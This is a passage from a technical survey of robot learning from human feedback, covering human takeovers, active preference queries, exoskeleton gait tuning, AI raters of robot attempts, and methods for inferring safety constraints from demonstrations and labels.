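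$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions, $a_i$ is the robot's action in dimension $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted human correction, and $\sigma_i$ is how much corrections vary. Suppose two joints have $\sigma$ values of 0.1 and 0.3, and the limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. A departure of 0.2 from the predicted correction in only the joint with $\sigma = 0.3$ gives 0.22, which is within the limit. The same departure in only the joint with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives 2, which is far over it. The robot therefore stays close to people's corrections where they are consistent and can search for better actions where they vary. On the phone-charging task, people's corrections varied about three times as much in some joints as in others.

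The experiments compared BEE with two other methods for improving the same starting policies. RLT trains on takeovers but doesn't model how consistent they are, and DSRL uses no human input. The share of time under human control covers only training.

| Task | Success before | RLT | DSRL | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
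| Hanging a snack bag | 0.0% | 21.7% | 13.3% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 31.7% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

Each success rate comes from 60 trials, and for phone charging and cloth alignment it covers only the difficult final phase. HIL-SERL never succeeded on the snack or bowl task, even with a person in control more than 90% of the time. However, it had to learn both tasks without a pretrained VLA, and Zhao and colleagues say the practice budget was far too small for that.

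In the most worrying case, the phone charger, the starting policy failed in 6 of 60 trials, but it failed in 25 after training with RLT and in 22 after DAgger, even though people supplied corrections throughout. The RLT policy eventually recovered, reaching 96.7% success with about three times as much practice, but people using a real robot would have to rely on the worse policy in the meantime. Developers may need to safeguard a working policy during further training, for instance by testing each update before using it and keeping the old version available.

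BEE's constraint helps the robot learn efficiently from people, but it is not a safety constraint in the usual sense. Training balances it against the reward, and Zhao and colleagues report that the rate of violations settles well above zero. The correction model also doesn't run after training, so the constraint does not check the robot's actions once people have left.

### Turning a takeover into a reusable rule

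Even a good takeover shows what to do in only one arrangement of objects. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, ask the person to add a short explanation, and use it to write a cost that applies in new arrangements. Suppose a mug is about to hit a coffee machine. The person steers it round and says to keep it clear of the machine. A vision-language model finds the mug, machine and tray in the camera images, follows their positions, and writes a small program of the form

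$$C=g\,\big(C_{\text{correction}}+\lambda\,C_{\text{task}}\big).$$

The gate $g$ is 1 when the correction is relevant, such as when the mug is near the machine, and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{correction}}$ measures the unwanted behaviour, such as too little clearance, and $C_{\text{task}}$ keeps the robot working towards its goal.

The program must then fit the takeover it is based on, scoring the unwanted behaviour higher before the takeover than during it. The lowest score just before the takeover becomes the threshold for stepping in. If the mug was 1, 2 and then 4 centimetres too close, the threshold is 1. During later tasks, the robot checks the score continuously. When the score exceeds the threshold, the VLA proposes several chunks of actions, a model predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted score.

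In simulation, Bahety and colleagues collected five to eight corrections per task. On a coffee-mug task, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials in new arrangements after eight corrections, compared with 28% after fine-tuning on takeovers with a version of HG-DAgger. On three real-world tasks, such as loading a coffee pod, the robot received three to six corrections per task and completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a separate test, the researchers steered the mug towards a steam handle in ten new scenes, and a rule learned from a single correction prevented the collision every time. This is encouraging, but a rule that failed 26% of the time would still prevent all ten collisions about one time in twenty.

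The rules can only describe what the cameras can locate. They do not represent contact force, so a robot could learn from them to keep a glass away from an edge but not to hold it gently. The robot also picks the best of the available actions, even if all of them are bad.

A slow supervisor would also make the rules less safe. If the person had reacted only when the mug was 3, 4 and 5 centimetres too close, the threshold would have been 3, and the robot would step in later from then on. Bahety and colleagues use the lowest threshold from all corrections of the same type, so one quick takeover can make up for several late ones, but if every takeover is late, the robot will still step in too late.

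### Can a supervisor react in time?

A takeover prevents harm only if the person notices the danger, decides to act and gains control before the harm occurs, so its safety depends on the robot's speed as well as on the person. Suppose a knife is 30 centimetres from a guest and moving towards them at half a metre per second. It will reach them in 0.6 seconds. In BEE's algorithm, control passes to the person only between chunks of actions, which last a third of a second on the phone-charging task. If the supervisor needs half a second to notice and react, the takeover could take up to 0.83 seconds, and the knife would travel 42 centimetres in that time. At a tenth of a metre per second, it would travel only 8 centimetres, and the same supervisor could stop it before it reached the guest.

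Taking control of a humanoid takes even longer. ROVE's supervisor pauses the robot while the operator gets into position, and the researchers cut the pause from the training data. Pausing works when the robot is standing at a whiteboard, but it wouldn't work if the robot were carrying a hot pan over someone's lap or losing its balance on the stairs. The researchers say that intervening safely is an unsolved problem for robots that walk as they work.

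Good training data and safety also require takeovers at different times. Zhao and colleagues' operators take over when the robot is about to fail in a way it can't recover from, and ROVE's operators also step in close to failure. Waiting that long shows the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, and does little harm when it is handling a phone charger. If the robot is handling a knife, the operator should step in much earlier. But methods that learn from the timing of takeovers would then treat acceptable behaviour as bad, which could make the robot overcautious. Wang also notes that people's decisions to intervene don't always match whether the robot is failing.

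The share of time a person spends controlling a robot is a poor measure of how much attention the work demands. The snack-hanging task took 70 practice attempts of 30 to 60 seconds each, or 35 to 70 minutes. BEE's operator controlled the robot for 17% of that time, about 6 to 12 minutes, but had to watch for all of it. Spencer and colleagues likewise say that letting people choose when to take over reduces but doesn't eliminate the burden of staying alert. A low intervention rate also doesn't prove that a robot is safe, because it leaves out any danger that the supervisor missed or didn't act on.

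Supervisors may also find it harder to stay alert as the robot improves. Suppose a robot makes 100 dangerous mistakes a month and its supervisor misses 5% of them, so five get through. After more training it makes only ten, but the supervisor has grown bored and misses half, so five still get through. These numbers are invented, and success and intervention rates can't show how close they are to the real ones. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often supervisors miss a danger or react too late, over whole working days and with robots that rarely fail.

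People can take their time marking a text assistant's answers without putting anyone at risk. Some of the best corrections to robots are also made without time pressure. The sentences that Kwon and colleagues used on their real robot took 40 to 80 seconds each to write, after the attempt was over. A supervisor doesn't have that long when a robot is moving a knife towards a guest. When a danger develops faster than a person can react, something else has to intervene, such as an automatic check that vetoes an action without teaching a better one, or the robot has to stop early enough to ask for help.

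## Choosing which questions to ask a person

A person who compares two recorded trajectories doesn't have to react in time, and nobody is in danger while they think. But each answer conveys at most one *bit* of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely candidate rewards. Identifying one of 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least ten answers, even if the person never makes a mistake. Asking about several respects at once, such as speed and care, yields more information per pair, but a badly chosen pair still wastes the person's time and two rollouts.

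### Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know

Bıyık and colleagues represent the robot's knowledge as a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible reward weights $w$. When the person answers query $Q$ by choosing option $q$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w)\;\propto\;P(q\mid Q,w)\;b_{\text{old}}(w).$$

The robot updates its beliefs from answers the same way it does from demonstrations and pushes. If two hypotheses predict opposite answers and people choose the option that fits their real preference 90% of the time, one answer can raise the belief in a hypothesis from 50% to 90%, and a second answer that agrees can raise it to about 99%.

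Real weights can take any value, so the robot samples some from its belief and uses them to score possible queries. Finding the best sequence of queries would take too much computation, so the robot picks the best next query, updates its belief and repeats.

### Volume removal and information gain

Two rules for scoring a query are common. *Volume removal* favours queries whose answers should eliminate as much of the belief as possible. Let $\bar P(q)$ be the probability of answer $q$, averaged over the belief. That answer eliminates a share $1-\bar P(q)$, so the expected share is

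$$V(Q)=\sum_q \bar P(q)\,\big(1-\bar P(q)\big).$$

With two options, the maximum is 0.5, which a question reaches whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues show that such a question can still be too hard for a person to answer. Suppose a car knows only that its owner wants to merge at a speed between 20 and 30 mph. Asking "24.9 or 25.1 mph?" would divide the range in half if answered accurately, but a person couldn't tell the two speeds apart and would have to guess. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, "22 or 28 mph?" divides the range at the same point, and most people could answer it.

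*Information gain* takes the person's uncertainty into account as well as the robot's:

$$I(Q)=H\big(q\mid Q\big)-\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q\mid Q,w)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights, which comes only from the person's own inconsistency. The table scores four queries when hypotheses A and B are equally likely:

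| Query | Chance of choosing the first option if A is true | The same if B is true | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person can't tell the options apart | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A and B predict opposite answers, and the person is right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.12 bits |
| A and B predict opposite answers, and the person is right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
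| A and B predict the same answer | 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0 bits |

In the third row, the robot is completely unsure of the answer (1 bit), but a person who is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of noise, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. Volume removal gives this query the same score as one the person would answer at random. Showing the same trajectory twice is the worst possible query under information gain, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that it is among the best under volume removal.

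In the researchers' user studies, 15 people answered queries about simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered queries about a real Fetch arm. Each participant saw 15 queries from each rule in random order. Participants rated the information-gain queries significantly easier on all three tasks, and for the two simulated tasks they also preferred the final behaviour that information gain produced. In separate tests with simulated raters, information gain needed fewer answers to learn the weights and led to fewer wrong answers.

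### Demonstrations first, then questions

In their full method, DemPref, Bıyık and colleagues collect demonstrations before asking any queries. They offer a theorem that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. The robot doesn't choose the demonstration, so the demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but seeing it first can help the robot choose a better query. This argument is enough to prove the theorem for a single query. For a longer series, the proof also assumes that choosing the best next query at each step produces the better series, and the researchers acknowledge that this greedy approach has no theoretical guarantee. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly.

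Having a demonstration at all mattered more. With simulated raters, one demonstration and 10 queries were as effective as 30 queries alone for learning a driving reward. But more demonstrations did not always help. On a simulated Fetch arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, learning was slower with three than with one.

Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 queries. Participants judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task and significantly preferred DemPref for future use. Some robots trained only on demonstrations never reached for the goal, because they had learned to avoid the block too strongly. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier,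 and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each query, or about 11 minutes in total. The result supports adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it is not evidence for information gain, because DemPref chose its queries by volume removal.

### When to stop asking

Each answer leaves less to learn, so at some point another query isn't worth the trouble. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from the information gain and stop when even the best remaining query has a negative value:

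$$\max_Q\,\big[I(Q)-c(Q)\big]<0.$$

Suppose the designer decides that one bit is worth a minute of the person's time. A 12-second query must then provide more than 0.2 bits to be worth asking, so the robot would ask the 0.53-bit query from the table but not the 0.12-bit one. Once no single query is worth the time it takes, the robot can stop for good. No series of queries would be worth the time either, because under the model several queries together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. In tests with simulated raters, the rule stopped close to the best moment.

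The penalty for asking a query can reflect more than time. The researchers lowered it when the two options differed mainly in one feature, since people may find such differences easier to interpret. A designer could also raise it to account for wear on the robot's arm or the chance of breaking a plate.

However, the rule measures how uncertain the robot is, not how much harm a wrong belief could do. A tenth of a bit of doubt about napkin placement counts the same as a tenth of a bit about knives. The rule also relies on the robot's list of features being complete. If grip force isn't on the list, no query appears informative about it, and the robot may stop asking before it learns how firmly to hold a wine glass.

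### Asking several questions at once

If the robot prepares a batch of queries, people don't have to wait between them. This suits physical robots, because the arm can record all the rollouts before anyone judges them. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries, however, would usually produce ten versions of the same query. If two copies of the 90% query had independent errors, the first answer would provide 0.53 bits of information and the second only 0.21. A real person would probably repeat their first answer, so the second would add no information.

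Batch methods therefore look for queries that are informative but different from one another. Bıyık and colleagues had earlier developed several such methods, including one based on determinantal point processes, which select items at random but rarely pick similar ones together. They note that these methods also work with information gain. The disadvantage of a batch is that the robot can't use the first answer to choose the second query.

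### Asking about what changes behaviour

Information gain gives every weight equal importance, even if some have almost no effect on what the robot does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, choose queries by their expected effect on behaviour instead. Their rule imagines each possible answer, draws pairs of rewards from the belief that would result, and measures how well the two rewards in each pair agree:

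$$Q^{\ast}=\arg\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid q}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big].$$

The designer chooses the measure of agreement, $f$. For example, $f$ could be high when both rewards rank a set of trajectories in the same order. Once all the plausible rewards agree on that ranking, further queries are pointless, even if the exact weights are still unknown.

The trajectories can come from the place where the robot will work, even if people answer questions about behavior in a simulator. In experiments on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task, the method learned rewards that transferred to new settings up to 85% better than the previous best approach. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

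The designer's choice of trajectories matters for safety. Suppose the arm carries a hot pan at one dinner in a hundred. In a set drawn from ordinary dinners, two rewards that disagree only about hot pans agree 99% of the time, so the rule would be unlikely to select a question about pans. The designer would have to include hazardous situations more often than they occur in normal use. An earlier rule by Wilde and colleagues, which Ellis and colleagues describe, chooses the two plausible rewards for which following the wrong one would lose the most, and shows the person the best trajectory under each. This could reveal rare but serious disagreements, but only if the candidate rewards include a large penalty for harm. The robot must also be able to compute the best trajectory for any reward.

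Choosing queries is harder with neural-network rewards because the policy changes during training. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that many methods waste questions on old rollouts that the current policy would hardly ever repeat. Their method, PoLiCER, asks about behaviour that is likely under the current policy. This focus can make the reward model overfit to early answers, so the method also resets parts of the learner from time to time. PoLiCER consistently outperformed earlier methods on walking and manipulation tasks.

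*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) addresses the opposite danger, that a single policy settles too early and produces only similar rollouts. The method trains a varied population of policies, which gives people pairs that are easier to tell apart. It was much more robust to raters' mistakes on similar trajectories. Neither paper's abstract reports tests with human raters. On a real arm, a more varied population would also produce more rollouts that are strange and possibly dangerous.

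### The most informative question may be dangerous

In the earlier example, 50 careful demonstrations barely distinguished a 5-point penalty for breaking a glass from a 50-point one, because the shortcut would have earned only 1 extra point. The robot could instead ask the person to choose between the careful route and a shortcut that earns 10 extra points but breaks a glass. A person whose penalty is 5 points would almost certainly choose the shortcut, while one whose penalty is 50 would refuse it. If the person chooses the careful route, that single answer favours the 50-point penalty by about 150 to 1.

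This query would yield 0.97 bits, close to the maximum, and neither selection rule gives the robot a reason not to ask it. Filming both options on a real arm means letting the robot break a glass, and a query about a knife near a face is too dangerous to film. The robot could instead show an animation or a video generated by a learned simulator, provided that the person can judge the danger from a picture. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses the term *region of avoidance* for trajectories that the robot should never put into a query, however informative they would be.

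### When the rater feels every option

A person wearing a robotic exoskeleton has to judge its gait by walking in it rather than watching a video, so every query exposes them to the gaits being compared. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues studied this in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), using Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints. They limited the choices to a library of precomputed gaits, generated by a method for dynamically stable walking, with 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres.

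Wearers decided when to end each trial, then said whether it was better than the previous one and could suggest a longer or shorter step. The researchers asked only about consecutive trials because people had trouble remembering more than two. To choose the next gait, the algorithm drew one plausible set of preferences from its probability distribution over the wearer's preferences and tried the gait that best fit that set. Most trials therefore used gaits the wearer was likely to enjoy.

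Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials. They then walked with the gaits the model rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits in the order the model predicted, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. The wearers' measured energy use did not indicate their preferences, because the exoskeleton does the walking for them.

Real gaits have many more adjustable parameters. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) handled them by searching along one line through the space of gaits at a time. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still learns directly from each wearer, partly because the alternative, a model trained on other people's preferences, requires expensive data collection.

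An algorithm that tries only promising gaits learns little about why people dislike the others. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) set out to map exoskeleton wearers' preferences across all gaits except those that feel unsafe or uncomfortable. Wearers compared consecutive gaits and also put each one into an ordered category, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". With five categories, each label can provide up to 2.3 bits of information, and the lowest category marks the gaits to avoid.

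The algorithm keeps an estimate $\hat f(a)$ of how much the wearer would like gait $a$, along with an uncertainty $\hat\sigma(a)$. It considers only gaits for which

$$\hat f(a)+\lambda\,\hat\sigma(a)>b_1,$$

where $b_1$ is the upper limit of the lowest category. Among those, it picks the gait with the highest information gain. Suppose a gait has an estimated value of −0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6, and the limit is 0. With $\lambda=0.5$, the total is 0.1 and the wearer may have to try it. With $\lambda=-0.45$, the total is −0.47 and the algorithm leaves it out.

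In simulation, lower values of $\lambda$ led to fewer bad gaits. With $\lambda$ at −0.45, the algorithm predicted preferences among the acceptable gaits about as well as it did with no restriction. Keeping queries tolerable therefore sacrificed almost no useful accuracy in this test, perhaps because the researchers didn't need accurate predictions about the gaits they were avoiding.

The robot still has to find the boundary by trial, starting with a randomly chosen gait. Li and colleagues accept an occasional bad gait because it is unpleasant rather than catastrophic, and they consider methods that rule out every unsafe action too conservative for this purpose. That reasoning would not apply to a robot handling a knife, because that robot would need to know the boundary before its first attempt.

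### Replacing people with AI raters

An AI model can answer thousands of queries, which would tire a person. RL-VLM-F (2024), an early method, uses a vision-language model to pick which of two attempts ended closer to the goal, based on their final images. Liang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5 mini on pairs of attempts that differed in quality. It picked the better attempt in 55.5% of pairs, compared with 82.5% for their own model, Robometer, which compares images from the whole attempt. If a robot drops a plate and it lands in the right place, the final image won't show the drop.

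When two hypotheses are equally likely and predict opposite answers, the information gain from one answer is 0.33 bits if the rater is right 82.5% of the time, but less than 0.01 bits if the rater is right 55.5% of the time. It would take about 60 answers at the lower accuracy to match one from a person who is right 90% of the time, and that assumes the model's errors are independent. If the model always misjudges the same kind of rollout, more answers make the robot more confident in the mistake.

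Other AI raters give scores. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on rating 2,831 robot attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The paper's own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini came second at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, was off by 0.91. The general models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.89.

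Such raters are hard to train because few failures are recorded. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from successful recordings by cutting the video short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. The robot doesn't have to fail, which makes the technique safe but also means that the examples contain no new accidents.

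The researchers then used the scores for reinforcement learning on a real arm. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the drawer task, the difference between RoboReward and the person is only two successes in 20. Gemini's results are clearly worse, and individual scores suggest why. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, it generated a description in which the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. It apparently filled in what usually happens next, which is a problem because a safety rater has to notice when that doesn't happen.

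Liang and colleagues tested this more directly on 100 real attempts, 70 of which failed. Half of the failures were irreversible drops or spills, and in the other half the robot made too little progress. On F1, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, Robometer averaged 0.81, RoboReward 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. The researchers warn that Robometer may still miss failures that are rare, subtle or specific to one task.

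These results support using AI raters for frequent judgements about progress, where a mistake has minor consequences, and saving people's time for questions about harm. Robometer, like a person judging from video, can't detect contact forces, and Liang and colleagues did not train it to predict safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate output for safety, but training it would require examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.

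## Learning safety constraints from human feedback

People's safe-or-unsafe labels can also help train the robot itself. Without them, safety is only one part of an overall preference score, and the robot can trade it for other things. Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 points for each second saved and deducts 1,000 points for an injury. If a fast movement past a guest saves two seconds and injures someone once in 10,000 times, it gains 0.2 points and loses 0.1 on average, so the robot chooses it every time. Raising the penalty lowers the injury risk that the robot will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the robot would reject that movement but accept an equally fast one with an injury risk of one in 100,000.

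Unlike a penalty, which enough reward can outweigh, a safety constraint permits the same amount of risk no matter how much reward the robot could earn. Comparisons between trajectories, like demonstrations, reveal little about how large a penalty should be, because people almost always reject a clearly worse trajectory, whether it is worse by 5 points or by 50.

### How rarely the data contain an accident

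Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 contains a collision. Then 500 pairs, or 1,000 trajectories, contain one collision on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. For a 95% chance of at least one, people would have to compare about 1,500 pairs, which would contain three collisions on average. XDOF's six workstations would need more than six days to record those pairs.

Forming more pairs from the same recordings doesn't help. Torne and colleagues recorded at most 400 rollouts per task, and at this collision rate, 400 rollouts have a 67% chance of containing no collision.

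A reward model that ignored collisions completely could still predict 499 of 500 answers correctly, so the problem would barely show up in standard accuracy tests. A single collision is also little evidence of its cause unless the rater adds a reason. If the arm was moving too fast while carrying the only red cup in the data, the model could attribute the collision to either the speed or the cup.

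When there are too few examples of unsafe behaviour, developers can study what careful people avoid, ask people directly whether behaviour is safe, or collect more unsafe examples, usually in a simulator.

### Inferring constraints from what people avoid

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* takes demonstrations and a known reward, and produces a constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the framework to *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It adds a factor $\varphi$ to the Boltzmann model of a demonstrator:

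$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\varphi(\tau),$$

where $\varphi(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory satisfies every constraint and 0 if it breaks one. In practice, a neural network estimates it for each state and action.

The method can find only those constraints that make the demonstrator give up some reward. Suppose a shortcut past a guest would earn 3 points more than a detour. With $\beta=1$ and no constraint, a person would take the detour only 5% of the time. If the shortcut is forbidden, they always take the detour, so one demonstration of it favours the constraint by about 21 to 1. But if the forbidden route is 5 points worse than the alternative, even ten demonstrations that avoid it favour the constraint by only 1.07 to 1, because people would rarely take that route even if it were allowed.

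The usual algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns as much of the known reward as the current constraint allows.
2. A second learner changes the constraint so that it penalises what this policy does and the demonstrator doesn't.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the second step as training a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart. If the policy cuts past the guest and the demonstrator never does, entering the space beside the guest is penalized, and the next policy has to take another route.

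The first step is dangerous because the early policies follow the reward before the constraint has been learned, so they go where the demonstrator took care not to. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object to this risk and add that the main offline alternative still needs recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint. Their method, CF-KKT, uses only safe demonstrations.

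CF-KKT relies on a property of optimal behaviour. If a small change to a demonstration would have earned more reward, something must have prevented the demonstrator from making it. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which the "KKT" stands for, express this with a multiplier $\lambda_t$ that measures how strongly the constraint opposes the reward at step $t$:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le 0,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\,c(s_t,a_t)=0.$$

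Suppose a demonstrator always carries the knife 20 centimetres from the guest, although passing closer would be quicker. The constraint must be opposing the reward, so $\lambda_t$ is positive. The last condition then makes $c$ zero, which places the limit at 20 centimetres. CF-KKT also learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state, and uses this model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. It treats these as examples of unsafe behaviour, although no robot has carried them out.

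In simulated control tasks, Zhang and colleagues recovered constraints better than earlier offline methods. But they assume that the demonstrations are locally optimal and, in the main setting, that the reward is known. People often don't act optimally. If someone swings wide around a chair out of habit, the method could infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

### Ranking demonstrations by how bad they are

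People can also supply bad examples and say how bad they are. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask a person to sort trajectories into groups such as good, bad and very bad. In one simulated task, a point moves towards a goal past two forbidden zones, with penalties of 10 and 100. Placing 60 trajectories in each of three groups gives 10,800 preference pairs without asking the person to compare trajectories pair by pair.

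These pairs reveal which zone is worse, but not that it is ten times worse. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore also ask for the rough size of the gaps, for instance that the step from bad to very bad is four times the step from good to bad. They add a margin $m$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)-m}}{e^{R(\tau_1)-m}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}.$$

Without a margin, a reward gap of 2 gives a predicted preference of 88%. With a margin of $m=2.9$, the same prediction requires a gap of 4.9, so training moves the two groups' rewards further apart. The researchers tried several sets of margins and kept the one whose learned rewards best matched the person's description.

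The Bayesian algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change, either to a penalty or to whether a feature counts as a constraint. It keeps changes that explain the rankings better and occasionally keeps worse ones, so that over time it visits each explanation about as often as the evidence warrants. Because it never has to train a new policy, it finished in about 55 minutes on two simulated walking robots, compared with around six hours for an earlier method that learns from demonstrations. It also located a hidden barrier more accurately, with a squared error of 0.07 on one robot, compared with 70 for the earlier method. The comparison is uneven because the Bayesian method received 100 trajectories that a person had marked as bad, while the earlier method received no such labels.

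What the method produces is also still a penalty, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

### Learning a cost function from safe and unsafe labels

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces RLSF, a method that learns a cost function that can serve as a constraint. The robot practises, and an evaluator watches some of its trajectories in segments, labelling a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. RLSF then has to infer from these labels which moments were unsafe.

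The obvious approach multiplies the probabilities that each step is safe. Over long segments this fails numerically. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is 0.004%, and the training signal becomes unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, its estimate approaches

$$\hat p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+d_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)},$$

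where the two $d$'s measure how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. A step costs 1 if the estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Labeling whole segments gives many harmless steps the wrong label. Lifting a knife from the rack is safe, but it comes before every accident with a knife. If the lift occurs in 40 safe segments and 60 unsafe ones, RLSF marks it as unsafe. If the labels are correct, RLSF never marks an unsafe step as safe, because no safe segment contains one. A policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit therefore also keeps the true cost within it, provided that the labels cover every state the robot reaches. However, the policy is overcautious, and this problem disappears entirely only if the evaluator labels single steps.

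To save the evaluator's time, RLSF shows only trajectories that contain enough states unlike those already labelled. In one comparison, this took about 1,950 queries and worked better than selecting 2,000 at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. On 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of an algorithm that knew the true cost function. Chirra and colleagues also used the learned cost, without any new labels, to train a simulated robot with a different body to reach goals. That robot incurred a cost of 37.3 against a limit of 40. Developers could therefore collect labels once and reuse the learned cost when they change the hardware, at least if the danger depends on the surroundings and not on the robot's own speed or strength.

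### Separate comparisons for reward and harm

Developers of text assistants faced a similar problem when helpfulness conflicted with harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), people compare answers twice, once for each quality. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model. The assistant then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its cost within a limit.

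Comparisons alone don't show where the safety limit is, so people also label each answer safe or unsafe. Training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero, so the model learns to assign positive costs to unsafe answers and negative costs to safe ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this method gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained assistant is to satisfy the constraint.

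Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that a cost model can rank and label every trajectory correctly and still understate the danger by getting the size of the costs wrong. One accident often leads to others, since a robot that has hit an obstacle tends to stay near it. Most trajectories therefore have low costs and a few have very high costs, but the Bradley-Terry model tends to learn costs spread more evenly around the limit.

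For example, suppose nine rollouts have a true cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 150:

| | Nine ordinary rollouts | One bad rollout | Average | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 150 | 24 | 20 |
| Learned cost, standard model | −0.4 | 3 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Learned cost, bad rollout raised by 1 | −0.4 | 4 | 0.04 | 0 |

The policy is too dangerous, but it passes the test in the second row. The last row shows the repair, which Li, Ruan and Geng call a dead zone. Their method, PbCRL, trains the cost of an unsafe trajectory to exceed a positive number $\delta$ instead of zero:

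$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau)-\delta)}}.$$

The standard model predicts "unsafe" with 95% confidence at a cost of about 3, and PbCRL with $\delta=1$ does so at about 4. During later practice, people label a small batch of new trajectories, and the algorithm adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. PbCRL also trains the cost model to produce more spread-out costs, because nearly equal costs give the policy little guidance on what to change.

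The researchers compared the methods on simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. Each cell gives the true cost and then the reward:

| Task | Cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Pushing an object | 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
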